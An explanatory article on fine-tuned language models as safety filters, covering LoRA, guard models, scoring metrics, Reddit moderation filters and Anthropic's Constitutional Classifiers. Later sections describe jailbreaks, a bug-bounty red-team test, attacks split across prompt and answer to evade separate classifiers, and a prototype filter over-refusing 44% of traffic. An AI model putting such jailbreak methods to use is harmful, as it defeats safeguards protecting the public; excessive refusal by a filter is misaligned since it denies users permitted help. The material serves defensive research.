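# Fine-tuned language models as safety filters, and how fine-tuning can make a model worse

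## What fine-tuning does to a language model, and how a filter is scored

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a chosen set of examples. It is a common way to turn a general-purpose large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, into a tool for one job, such as filtering. A filter decides whether a piece of text may pass. Companies use filters to check what people type into a chatbot and what the chatbot answers, online communities use them to enforce their rules, and safety researchers use them to grade other models in tests. A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to label a chatbot's prompts and answers as safe or unsafe.

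Fine-tuning can also make a model worse, because training it for one task changes the same internal numbers that all its other abilities depend on. A tuned model can lose general skills, stop refusing harmful requests, or keep applying the rules in its training examples when someone wants it to apply different ones.

### Training a model further

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The model's weights are the numbers that turn the input into those probabilities. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has eight billion of them. The original training on a huge body of text sets the weights, and fine-tuning then adjusts them. The base model is the model before the fine-tuning under discussion, so a chatbot that has already been through several rounds of training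 can still be the base model for the next one.

For a filter, a training example is a text x together with its correct label y, say "unsafe". The training program runs the text through the model, looks up the probability that came out for the correct label, and turns it into a penalty, the loss. The standard choice is the cross-entropy loss, averaged over N examples:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

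If the model gave the correct label a probability of 0.9, the example adds about 0.1 to the sum. At 0.5 it adds 0.7, and at 0.01 it adds 4.6, so confident mistakes dominate the sum. The program then computes whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, and changes the weight slightly in that direction. It repeats this over the whole set of examples, often several times, and each pass through the set is called an epoch.

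Teams that train filters usually count only the label in this sum. For example, the loss in *VRLLM* (2026), a method for classifying records from tables, covers only the final label token. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a loss doesn't require the model to account for the rest of the text, so the model can rely on any cue that happens to separate safe from unsafe examples. In the paper's example, the phrase "credit card details" dominated the verdicts of several guard models, and moving the phrase elsewhere in the sentence could reverse the verdict. The example rests on three variants of one prompt, but it follows from the formula that the loss lets a model rely on such cues.

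In full fine-tuning the program may change every weight. That is expensive, and each tuned version is as large as the original. The usual cheap alternative is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W₀. The model then computes with

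W = W₀ + BA

The saving depends on the rank r, the width of the thin matrices. For a matrix with n_in inputs and n_out outputs, LoRA trains r × (n_in + n_out) numbers (*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, 2023). For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, full fine-tuning adjusts 16,777,216 weights, while LoRA trains 65,536, about 0.4% as many. On GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. They found that LoRA was about as good as full fine-tuning, or better, on the models they tried.

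B starts at zero, so a LoRA model begins training with exactly the behaviour of its base model, and anyone who keeps BA in a separate file can remove it to recover the base model. While BA is in place, the model's behaviour can change a great deal even though the original weights are frozen, because the model computes with the sum of those weights and BA, and small additions to many matrices can have a large effect on the output.

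### Getting a verdict out of the model

One way to get a verdict is to have the tuned model write it. The program need not wait for a written answer, since the probabilities for the next token already contain it. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, an open platform for filtering chatbot traffic, take the raw scores z that the model computes for the words "safe" and "unsafe" as its first output token, and convert them:

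p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe))

If the score for "unsafe" is higher by 2, the probability of "unsafe" is 0.88. *Granite Guardian* (2024) describes a refinement for a guard model whose label words are "Yes" and "No". The refinement is to add up the probabilities of each word's likely variants, with different capitals and spacing, before comparing the two totals.

The other way is to replace the layer that predicts words with a small scoring layer. After a language model processes a text, it holds a long list of numbers at the last token that reflects the whole text. The scoring layer multiplies each number by a trained weight and adds up the results. For Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion weights, this layer has only 1,024 weights, according to *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026). A fixed function then converts the total to a probability between 0 and 1. The layer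 can also have several outputs. The Polish filter in *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) has five, so one text can count as both hateful and vulgar.

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a family of guard models built both ways. The generative version writes a label once an answer is complete, while the streaming version has scoring layers that rate each token as the chatbot produces it, so a system can cut an answer off halfway. At 8 billion parameters, the generative version averaged an F1 of 0.900 on English prompts and the streaming version 0.883 (F1 is a combined measure of accuracy, defined below). Both averages use the better of two strictness settings on each benchmark, which inflates them.

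*Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (Yousefiramandi and Cooney, 2025) compared the two designs on patent texts. With one label per document, the best scoring-layer model in the main comparison reached an F1 of 0.860 and the best label-writing model 0.853, a difference well within chance. On a task with several labels per document, changing only the label format, from letter codes to a structured list, raised the label-writing model's F1 from 0.262 to 0.838. The scoring layer does not depend on a label format, but three of four training runs of the leading scoring-layer model never converged on a usable solution on that task.

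Both designs produce a tuned classifier. A prompted classifier is a general model that gets its sorting instructions in the prompt, with its weights unchanged. Developers can change its policy (the written rules on what is allowed) by editing the prompt, while a tuned classifier may need new labelled examples and another round of training.

Fine-tuning improves accuracy on the task the model is trained for, especially in small models. On the single-label patent task, Yousefiramandi and Cooney got an F1 of 0.21 by prompting an untuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, while the tuned 3B model scored 0.860. Large models came much closer: Claude Opus 4.6 with five worked examples in its prompt reached 0.823, and GPT-5 reached 0.807. On 400 test documents, the gap between the tuned model and Claude is about 15 documents. The comparison is stronger evidence for tuning a small model than for choosing a tuned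 small model over the best general model, because those large models are now several releases old and the task involved patents rather than harmful messages.

### Scoring a filter

Suppose a million messages pass through a filter and 1% of them, 10,000, are harmful. The filter has these properties:

- Its recall, the share of harmful messages that it flags, is 90%. It catches 9,000 and misses 1,000.
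- Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless messages that it wrongly flags, is 1%. There are 990,000 harmless messages, so it wrongly flags 9,900.

Its precision, the share of flagged messages that are harmful, is therefore 9,000 out of 18,900, or about 48%. More than half of the alarms are false, even though the filter wrongly flags only 1% of harmless messages, because there are 99 times as many harmless messages as harmful ones.

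F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It runs from 0 to 1 and stays low if either is low. Here it is 0.62. Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, would be 98.9%, slightly below the 99% that a filter would score if it never flagged anything. Google advises against using accuracy for lopsided data of this kind in its teaching material on these measures.

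Unlike recall and the false-positive rate, precision and F1 depend on how common harm is in the test set. On a benchmark that is half harmful, the same filter's precision rises to 99% and its F1 to 0.94. On traffic in which one message in a thousand is harmful, its precision drops to about 8%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to defences against fraud and recommends reporting precision over a range of plausible base rates, since operators rarely know the true rate. When one case in a thousand is an attack, a defence that stops 90% of attacks needs a false-positive rate of 0.1% to reach even 47% precision.

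A filter flags an item when its score is above a threshold. Wang and Li let administrators set the threshold, and suggest 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more harmful items through. The middle row of the table shows the filter from the example. The other two rows show the same filter at different thresholds, using invented but plausible rates.

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Harmful caught | Harmless flagged | Precision | F1 |
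|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 97% | 5% | 9,700 | 49,500 | 16% | 0.28 |
| As in the example | 90% | 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% | 0.62 |
| Higher | 70% | 0.2% | 7,000 | 1,980 | 78% | 0.74 |

The setting with the highest F1 misses 3,000 harmful messages. F1 weights precision and recall equally. A team that wants to block weapons instructions may well accept the lower threshold, while a forum that hides posts automatically may not.

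The first release of Wróbel and colleagues' filter flagged talk of crime too readily, so they corrected the threshold for that category. On 3,000 prompts from real users, the smaller model's precision rose from 67% to 78% and its false-positive rate fell from 1.20% to 0.63%. But on a benchmark made up almost entirely of crime-related prompts, its recall fell from 70% to 56%. They attribute the whole difference to the threshold. That can't be quite right, because a measure of how well the scores rank harmful texts above harmless ones also fell, from 0.974 to 0.959, and the threshold doesn't affect that measure.

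They could not report recall on the real prompts because their annotators had checked only the texts that some filter had flagged. This is a common problem. In the example, the 1,000 missed messages are among 981,100 that passed, so a reviewer would have to read nearly a thousand passed messages, on average, to find one miss.

Strictness also comes from the training data. The Qwen Team found that doubling the share of safe examples, from an even mix, made their guard model more permissive on borderline cases. (Their later description of the procedure has the two effects the other way round, which looks like a slip.)

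### Three kinds of damage

A filter can do badly on content that its training rules or examples don't cover. Many guard models learn a taxonomy, a fixed list of harm categories, which may not fit the text or policies they are later used with. On posts from the social network Bluesky, for example, Meta's guard model Llama Guard did worse than its own base model. Gaps in the training examples have a similar effect. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's assumed value to allow for risk. Hiding one can mislead investors, but a general filter is unlikely to flag the word. When the researchers removed the financial, medical and legal examples from their own guard model's training data, its F1 on specialist prompts fell from 0.933 to 0.853. On public benchmarks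 it fell only from 0.857 to 0.851, so those tests alone would hardly have revealed the gap.

A model can also lose general skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *CLSGen*, Yoon, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with a scoring layer, using only the scoring loss, and checked throughout training whether it could still write an answer in a required format. After the eleventh epoch it practically could not, and by the thirteenth it produced strings of unrelated word fragments. The agreement between the model's written answers and its scores had been falling from the start, so even a careful team that stopped well before the eleventh epoch would see some decline. When the researchers added a second term to the loss, for writing an explanation, at least 97% of outputs kept the required format.

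The third kind is lost safety behaviour. A chatbot refuses to help build a bomb because its developers trained it to refuse, and the next round of fine-tuning adjusts the same weights that store this training. If the new examples are all about customer service, for instance, nothing in the training loss rewards keeping the refusals, so the loss can fall steadily while the model becomes less likely to refuse.

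How much this damage matters depends on which model is damaged. A guard model is a separate layer, and Choi and colleagues point out that adding one need not change the chatbot. If the system reads only the guard model's score, users won't notice if the guard model can no longer write a sentence. The loss does matter if the filter has to explain its verdicts or apply a new policy from its prompt. The guard model's failures are wrong verdicts, which a team can count with the measures above, and the team can replace the filter without changing the chatbot. Damage to the chatbot directly affects the answers people read on any subject, including subjects that nobody thought to test after training it on something else.

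The filter and the chatbot are no longer separate once developers train the chatbot on the filter's verdicts. The Qwen Team tried this with a small chat model, rewarding it only when their guard model rated its output safe. On a test set of mostly harmful prompts, the share of safe responses rose from 47.5% to 99.7%, and refusals rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. Adding a reward for helpfulness and a penalty for refusing reduced refusals to 5.3%, with 86.5% of responses still safe.

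## Small tuned models that enforce the rules of Reddit communities

Reddit is a discussion site with thousands of communities, called subreddits. Each has its own written rules and volunteer moderators, who remove comments that break the rules. A comment that one community welcomes may be removed in another, so a filter with a single definition of harm won't suit them all. In *SLM-Mod*, Zhan, Goyal and colleagues (2025) built separate filters for 15 popular communities by fine-tuning small models on the moderators' past decisions. They compared these filters with much larger models that had only the community's rules in their prompts. In every community, the best tuned model agreed with the moderators more often than any of the prompted models did.

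### Training on what moderators removed

The labels come from an existing public collection of Reddit comments from 2016 and early 2017. *Decoding the Rule Book* (Kim, Beniwal and colleagues, 2025), which uses the same collection, explains that the compilers recorded comments as users posted them, then checked 24 hours later which ones moderators had removed. A positive label therefore means that moderators removed the comment within a day. It doesn't show which rule the comment broke or whether another moderator would have agreed.

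Zhan and colleagues drew about 5,000 removed and 5,000 surviving comments from each community, 150,000 in all, and kept a fifth for testing. They tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-NeMo-Instruct, all under 15 billion weights, with LoRA at rank 16, for one epoch on 8,000 comments per community. The tuning needed only one graphics card. The prompted models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and Cohere's Command R+, which has 104 billion weights. Every model received a comment, the comment before it and the community's rules, and answered "True" if the comment was undesirable or "False" if it wasn't.

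The table gives averages over the 15 communities. A coin flip would score about 50% on accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-NeMo-Instruct, tuned | 77.9% | 77.6% | 77.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, tuned | 77.2% | 76.6% | 77.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | 72.5% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 65.8% | 76.3% | 44.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 65.8% | 77.0% | 43.3% |
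| Command R+, prompted | 60.5% | 85.5% | 22.8% |
| Mistral-NeMo-Instruct, prompted | 61.3% | 81.5% | 27.2% |

The first and last rows show the same Mistral model with and without tuning, so the 17-point gain in accuracy is due to the tuning. Most of the gain comes from better recall, as the untuned model missed nearly three quarters of the comments that moderators had removed.

Flagging more comments, which can raise recall by itself, doesn't explain the whole result. On r/changemyview, a debating community, the tuned Mistral model made far fewer false alarms than an earlier release of GPT-4o at nearly the same recall. It caught 94% of the removed comments with a precision of 90%, while GPT-4o caught 90% with a precision of 72%.

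The tuned Mistral model's advantage over GPT-4o varied widely by community. Its accuracy was 20 points higher on r/askscience and 18 points higher on r/AskHistorians, which requires well-researched, expert-level answers, but only 3 points higher on r/movies. GPT-4o caught just 13% of what r/askscience moderators had removed. A general model can recognize an insult, but it probably doesn't classify a polite, poorly sourced answer to a science question as "undesirable".

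### The same filters on ordinary traffic

Moderators had removed half of the test comments. On Reddit the share is closer to 5%, so the base-rate arithmetic from the previous section applies. The tuned Mistral model wrongly flagged about 22% of the comments that moderators had left up, and GPT-4o about 14%. If those rates hold in 1,000 ordinary comments, 50 of which break the rules, the tuned model would catch 39 and wrongly flag about 209, while GPT-4o would catch 22 and wrongly flag about 131. For both models, only around 15% of the flagged comments would break the rules.

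Zhan and colleagues suggest using tuned models to pick out comments for human review, and prompted models, which they consider more precise, to remove comments automatically. The figures support the first suggestion, since moderators would read about a quarter of all comments and see nearly four fifths of the violations. But GPT-4o is too imprecise for automatic removal, since about six in seven of its removals would be wrong. Command R+ makes far fewer false alarms but misses more than three quarters of violations.

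The researchers also ran a test with only 1%, 5% or 10% removed comments, on the communities where tuning had worked best and worst. They scored it by AUC, the probability that a filter ranks a random removed comment above a random surviving one. With 1% removed, the tuned Mistral model averaged 0.79 and GPT-4o 0.70. This adds less than it seems to, because AUC doesn't depend on how common violations are. The figures are also almost the same as the two models' average accuracy on the balanced sets, 0.78 and 0.68, as one would expect if AUC were computed from yes-or-no answers. The researchers don't report precision for this test, which is the number a moderator would want.

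### Judging another community

A new community has no past decisions to train on, so Zhan and colleagues also tested each filter on the other communities' comments. They gave each filter the rules of the community it was tuned on, not those of the community it was judging. On r/IAmA, where people answer questions about their lives and work, the best filter from another community was the one from r/politics. It reached 75% accuracy, compared with 79% for the Mistral model tuned on r/IAmA. On r/movies, the best filters from other communities reached 80%, compared with 83% for the model tuned on r/movies. On r/askscience, they reached 65%, compared with 75%.

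The researchers picked these results as the best of dozens of combinations after seeing the scores. The average borrowed filter reached 64% on r/IAmA and 69% on r/movies, well below GPT-4o's 73% and 80%. The average beat GPT-4o only on r/askscience, where it reached 58%. A new community would need to know in advance which filter to borrow, so the researchers tested whether filters transfer better between communities with similar sizes, descriptions or rules. They found 4 significant correlations in 135 tests, fewer than the 7 or so expected by chance.

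A filter learns some norms that many communities share, but nobody can yet tell from the outside which communities share them. For a new community with no past moderation decisions, a prompted general model seems the safer way to start.

### What past decisions teach

A rule such as "be civil" leaves open how much sarcasm is too much. Moderators settle this in practice through thousands of decisions. When a model is tuned on those decisions, each removed comment leads it to give more weight to features that tend to accompany removal in that community, whether or not a rule mentions them.

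Kim and colleagues compared ChatGPT with BERT, a small language model from 2018, across 97 Reddit communities. BERT reached an average F1 of 0.81 after tuning on each community's moderation decisions. ChatGPT averaged 0.70 when the prompt named the community, and 0.68 when it also included the official rules. On r/fantasyfootball, adding the rules raised ChatGPT's F1 from 0.32 to 0.48, but tuned BERT scored 0.82.

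The researchers then trained a variant of BERT that can score single phrases, and looked for phrases that predicted removal in one community much more than elsewhere. On r/Games these included the names of games and companies. The researchers read the comments and found that moderators had often removed criticism of game companies, which no general norm about civility or quality obviously forbids. On r/fantasyfootball the phrases included "should I use", typical of users asking about their own teams. The community does have a rule against separate threads for such questions, but the data didn't show whether a comment came from a forbidden thread, so the model learned to treat the question itself as a sign of a violation.

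The weakness of this method is that the features that predict removal can include moderators' prejudices and accidents of the data. Kim and colleagues used chatbots to help write 50 harmless comments containing the word "mod", short for moderator. Of 60 community filters, 16 flagged all 50. The filters had some basis for this, because in 16% of communities, moderators had removed more than 90% of the comments in the data that mentioned "mod". But half the comments in the data were removed ones. If moderators removed 5% of all comments, the same pattern would mean that they removed only about a third of those mentioning "mod". A community that installed such a filter would remove even neutral comments about its moderators, and a larger share of them than the moderators did.

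Inconsistent moderation decisions can also mislead a model trained on them. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, studied 4.3 million moderation actions from 24 mostly political or controversial communities. About one in seven were part of disputes in which moderators, human or automated, had contradicted each other. Most disputes began with a bot's action. In one case, a keyword filter removed a comment containing "entrenched" because it matched "tren", a string on a list for a banned topic. Human moderators usually restored what bots had wrongly removed, but a data set that records each comment's status at a fixed time can miss a later reversal, and a model trained on it can learn the mistake as if it were policy.

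If moderators disagree more or less at random, training on thousands of their decisions tends to average out the noise, and the filter can end up more consistent than the moderators. Zhan and colleagues found a case of this on r/changemyview, where users award a "delta" to someone who changes their mind. The tuned models flagged several comments that misused deltas, and the test counted these flags as errors because the moderators had left the comments up. The researchers sided with the models, since a rule forbids such comments and the moderators had removed nearly identical ones in the training data.

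Bias doesn't average out in this way, because it points in the same direction every time. An ordinary test won't reveal it either. If the moderators unfairly removed one group's comments, the test set contains the same unfair removals, and a filter that copies them gets a higher score. Finding the bias takes new test comments, like the 50 about moderators, and someone to decide the right answers independently.

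### Tuning and prompting on other material

Tuning has also outperformed prompting outside Reddit. Maggini, Merzougui and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?*, compared the two approaches on ten data sets in five languages, covering fake news, strongly partisan news, political leaning and harmful tweets about COVID-19. They put more work into the prompts than Zhan and colleagues had, trying definitions from a political scientist, detailed codebooks, up to ten worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. Tuning still did better in 28 of 33 cases.

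The benefit of tuning depended on the task. For sorting news into left, centre and right, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged an F1 of 0.79 after tuning and about 0.42 with simple prompts. For harmful tweets in Arabic, tuning raised a Qwen model's score by only 0.012, from 0.851 with prompting to 0.863. On the English tweets, the same model did better with examples in its prompt (0.833) than with tuning (0.806).

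Maggini and colleagues also compared decoders with encoders. Decoders, the kind of model behind chatbots, read text from left to right. Encoders, such as BERT, read it in both directions at once and are usually much smaller. Tuned encoders were best on six data sets, mainly harmful tweets and partisan news, and tuned decoders on four, mainly fake news and political leaning. The researchers suggest that encoders are better at detecting style, while the larger decoders contain more knowledge about the world. On partisan articles, an encoder with 354 million weights scored 0.865, while the best decoder, with 8 billion, scored 0.820. *Detection of Illicit Content on Online Marketplaces using Large Language Models*, by Tran, Nguyen and Wilson (2026), also suggests that a task's difficulty matters. A tuned Llama 3.2 only matched older, simpler methods at telling illicit pages from legal ones, but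 clearly beat them at sorting pages into 40 categories.

An encoder can also serve as a guard model. Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, tuned one with 0.3 billion weights. It takes the text and the list of possible labels as input and scores every label in a single pass. On five benchmarks of harmful prompts it averaged an F1 of 0.877, compared with 0.894 for PolyGuard, the best guard model in the comparison. On chatbot answers it scored 0.827, compared with 0.841 for the best model. It took 26 milliseconds to check a short text, while an 8-billion-weight guard model took 426.

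The other models in the comparison were 23 to 90 times as large, but the largest was also the weakest on prompts, so the useful comparison is with PolyGuard, which is 23 times as large. Zaratiana and colleagues also chose their rule for combining labels because it gave the best average on these same benchmarks. With the plain safety label alone, the score on prompts is 0.870. The small model also has a clear weakness in that it reacts to single words. It flagged the fragment "Her email inbox." as a privacy violation, and on a benchmark full of harmless requests that sound dangerous it scored 0.743, against 0.947 for the best model. Even so, a loss of two or three points is modest given the model's speed. The result supports small tuned filters over large ones, but it doesn't show whether tuning works better than prompting, because all the other models were tuned guard models too.

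### Would newer general models close the gap?

The main objection to these comparisons is that the prompted models soon become outdated. Zhan and colleagues used GPT-4o, from 2024. Maggini and colleagues published in May 2026, but for reasons of cost and reproducibility they prompted only open models from 2024 with roughly 7 to 12 billion weights. Much stronger general models exist now. The prompts in *SLM-Mod* also put the large models at a disadvantage, because the researchers fetched the rules from Reddit years after the moderators had made the decisions.

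Newer models still seem to have the problem, though the evidence is limited. Alipour and colleagues gave GPT-5 Mini, from August 2025, each community's description and rules along with a comment. On decisions that human moderators had not disputed, it scored 0.59 on a version of F1 that averages over removals and approvals, where guessing gives about 0.5. A Llama model with 8 billion weights scored 0.60. On decisions where human moderators had disagreed with each other, GPT-5 Mini scored only 0.42. However, it is a small model and wasn't given the surrounding conversation. *GMP* (2026), a benchmark that changes the rules between tests, reports that more than 20 recent models did poorly when a rule contradicted the judgements they had learned in training. However, *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026), a study of prompted models on Bluesky, cites an earlier test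 on 95 subreddits in which commercial models applied rules about as well as human moderators.

Better reasoning can help a model apply a rule it has read, but it can't reveal that r/Games removes complaints about game companies, because that information is only in the moderators' decisions. A general model can read past decisions in its prompt. When Zhan and colleagues gave GPT-4o two or four random examples, its accuracy changed by less than two points, whereas their tuned models had learned from 8,000 examples. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (October 2026) describes a better method, which retrieves relevant precedents. In six large Reddit communities, this raised a model's score for reaching the exact outcome, including which rule a comment broke, by 12 points compared with giving it the same rules without precedents.

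That result suggests that much of the advantage of tuning comes from giving the model access to the community's decisions, and changing the weights is only one way to do that. With retrieval, a community that changes its rules can replace the old precedents, while a tuned filter needs retraining. Small tuned models still cost less and are more stable. An update to GPT-4o between May and August 2024 cut its recall on the Reddit comments from 56% to 45% with the same prompt, whereas a community that runs its own small model decides when it changes. To settle which approach is more accurate, someone would need to compare a small model tuned on a community's decisions with one of the best general models of 2026 given the same decisions to consult, and no one seems to have done this yet.

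## Anthropic's classifiers, trained from written rules

The Reddit filters learned from moderators' past decisions. A company that wants to stop its chatbot from helping with chemical weapons has no such archive, so Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, starts from written rules. A language model writes examples of allowed and forbidden text from these rules, and Anthropic fine-tunes a classifier on them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues introduced the method in *Constitutional Classifiers* in January 2025. By the summer of 2026, such filters guarded Anthropic's most capable public model, and harmless biology questions triggered them so often that the false alarms became a running joke.

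The filters are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to answer requests it would normally refuse. Sharma and colleagues worried most about universal jailbreaks, which work on the great majority of questions in a field. A jailbreak that works only occasionally is of little use to an untrained person who wants to make a weapon, because they need correct, detailed answers about many steps and can't tell a wrong answer from a right one.

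### From rules to training examples

Anthropic calls the rules a constitution. They list forbidden categories and permitted ones. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals and permit explanations of household chemicals. The permitted list is much longer. It includes crimes that have nothing to do with chemistry, such as making a fake ID, presumably because the chatbot itself is trained to refuse those requests. Sharma and colleagues found that a detailed permitted list made the classifier significantly better, since it adds harmless examples close to the boundary to the training data.

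The training examples come from a "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic trained to follow requests but not to refuse harmful ones. It writes requests in every category of the constitution, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Each example gets its label from its category, so nobody has to label it by hand. The helpful-only model still refuses occasionally, so a second, prompted model removes those refusals, which would otherwise be labeled "harmful" in the classifier's training data.

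The team then augments the data by making altered copies of each example that keep its meaning. Language models translate the examples, paraphrase them and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several changes. Another model generates new attacks from descriptions of old ones. Poor attack examples can make the classifier worse. Finally, to reduce false alarms, the team adds a pool of ordinary harmless text that came from contractors, not from customers' conversations.

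Sharma and colleagues then fine-tuned two classifiers on this material. The input classifier checks the user's prompt and outputs its classification as the next token. The output classifier checks the chatbot's answer with a scoring layer. They had also tried training the chatbot itself to refuse the attacks testers had found, but the refusals didn't generalize reliably, for example from ordinary text to computer code.

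Training from written rules makes it much easier to change policy than training on past decisions does. A Reddit community that changes its rules has to wait for moderators to apply them before it can retrain its filter, whereas Anthropic can edit the constitution, generate new examples and retrain immediately. However, the classifier learns only what Anthropic thought to write down, as the helpful-only model interpreted it.

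### Scoring an answer token by token

Like the Qwen Team's streaming guard model, the output classifier gives a score after every token, and the system stops the answer once a score exceeds the threshold. For an answer of T tokens, the training loss is

L = λ · L_NTP + Σ L_BCE(y, pₖ), summed over k = 1 to T

Here y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and pₖ is the probability of harm that the classifier gives after the first k tokens.

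L_NTP is the ordinary next-token loss, the penalty for predicting the answer's own words badly. Sharma and colleagues include it as regularization, to discourage the model from fitting accidental features of the labels, and λ sets its weight. A similar second term also preserved the model's ability to write in the experiment by Yoon and colleagues.

L_BCE is the binary cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a wrong verdict. It equals −log p if the complete answer is harmful and −log(1 − p) if it isn't.

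Suppose a harmful answer has three tokens and the classifier gives them scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The penalties are 2.30, 0.69 and 0.11. The first token gets the largest penalty, although nothing harmful may have appeared yet, so training pushes the classifier to predict whether an answer will become harmful.

Scoring each position separately doesn't quite match how the filter works in use. Once the system has stopped an answer, a low score on a later token can't bring it back. The researchers therefore also used the highest score so far as pₖ. Take a harmless answer with scores of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Scored separately, the three positions give a total loss of 1.82. Using the highest score so far raises the third score to 0.8 and the total loss to 3.32, so training penalizes a single false spike much more heavily. But training on the maximum alone is unstable, because only the highest-scoring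 token affects the weights. The researchers therefore started with separate scores and shifted gradually to the maximum over the first three quarters of training.

They also checked whether the filter stops answers soon enough. The complete system blocked 96.7% of 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts. In 117 of the 10,000 (1.17%), a user would have seen harmful information before the filter cut off the answer.

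### A prototype that refused 44% of traffic

Anthropic tested an early version of the classifiers, fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by offering up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Of the 405 people invited, about 183 took an active part. Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent a total of 4,720 hours on the test, with a range from 3,242 to 7,417.

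None of the testers' 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail an unguarded model gives in order to count. At full detail, the best report contained answers to five questions, and the best tester got answers to six across all their reports. Many of the high-scoring answers scored well because they were long, so these figures probably overstate what an attacker would have learned.

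But the prototype also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, which is too much for any company to use it. The test therefore showed that a very strict filter can withstand thousands of hours of attacks, but it didn't show whether a filter practical enough to use could do the same.

A partial test of each layer used a random tenth of the testers' prompts. Relying only on its own refusal training, the chatbot gave at least half-detailed answers to about one in seven of them. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. An improved version did even better on these prompts and refused only about 1.74% of traffic under rules with the same scope. However, the testers had aimed their prompts at the prototype, and nobody had tried to break the improved version by hand.

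The researchers also estimated how much a partly successful attack would help. In their model, someone must complete 50 steps in a row. With an unguarded model, each step succeeds 95% of the time. With the filter, the attacker gets a full answer 60% of the time and half an answer the other 40%. A step succeeds 50% of the time with half an answer, so the overall chance per step falls to 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. Over 50 steps, the chance of success falls by a factor of (0.95/0.77)⁵⁰, or about 36,000 (the researchers' own simulation gave about 100,000). This is why a filter with gaps can still be worth having, but the size of the reduction depends entirely on the assumption that nobody can repeat a failed step. The researchers acknowledge that real people can often recover by asking again.

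### The usable version and its prompted rivals

For the everyday version, Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, with more permitted categories, more augmentation and new thresholds. They also narrowed the rules to chemical weapons. The guarded system blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts built with techniques absent from the augmentation, while the same chatbot without classifiers blocked 14%.

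On 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That is about 19 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.55 points. The increase was larger on chemistry questions, as expected for a filter for chemical weapons. The classifiers also increased the computation needed to run the chatbot by 23.7%.

The team compared this system with three prompted classifiers, all based on the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The zero-shot version had only instructions. The chain-of-thought version wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The 32-shot version also had 32 labelled examples from the training data in its prompt. The tuned classifiers blocked more attacks than any of these, added fewer refusals and cost less.

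The difference in cost was large. An average exchange had 19,323 tokens of input and 607 tokens of output, so most of the expense is in processing the conversation. At Anthropic's list prices of the time, these token counts give an extra cost of about 24% for the tuned Haiku classifiers, in line with the published figure. The zero-shot and 32-shot classifiers come to about 89%, and the chain-of-thought classifier to about 100%, which doubles the cost of the chatbot. (The 32 examples add nothing because the calculation assumes that the system stores the processed prompt and reuses it.)

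Nearly all of this saving comes from using a smaller model. A prompted Haiku would cost about as much as a tuned one, but the comparison didn't include it. Fine-tuning made a small model more accurate at this task than a larger prompted one, which is also what Zhan and colleagues found on Reddit. The tuned classifiers had the advantage of training on many disguised attacks, while the prompted ones saw at most 32 examples. As in the Reddit study, the prompted models date from 2024. A current model would follow the rules in its prompt better, but running a large model on every conversation would still be expensive.

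Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data and found that, at a fixed false-positive rate, the larger ones caught more attacks. Larger input classifiers also lost less accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of attack. A team that tunes a very small model to save money therefore gives up some protection. With the size held constant, more training examples improved the classifiers substantially, and more kinds of augmentation generally helped too.

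### Screening everything with a probe

In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, described a series of cheaper and stronger designs. Further testing had found weaknesses in the older one, which judged the prompt and the answer separately. A text can look harmless alone and turn out to be harmful beside the other half of the conversation. (The attacks that exploited this also made the chatbot less competent. On a test of difficult science questions, its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one of them and 32% with another.)

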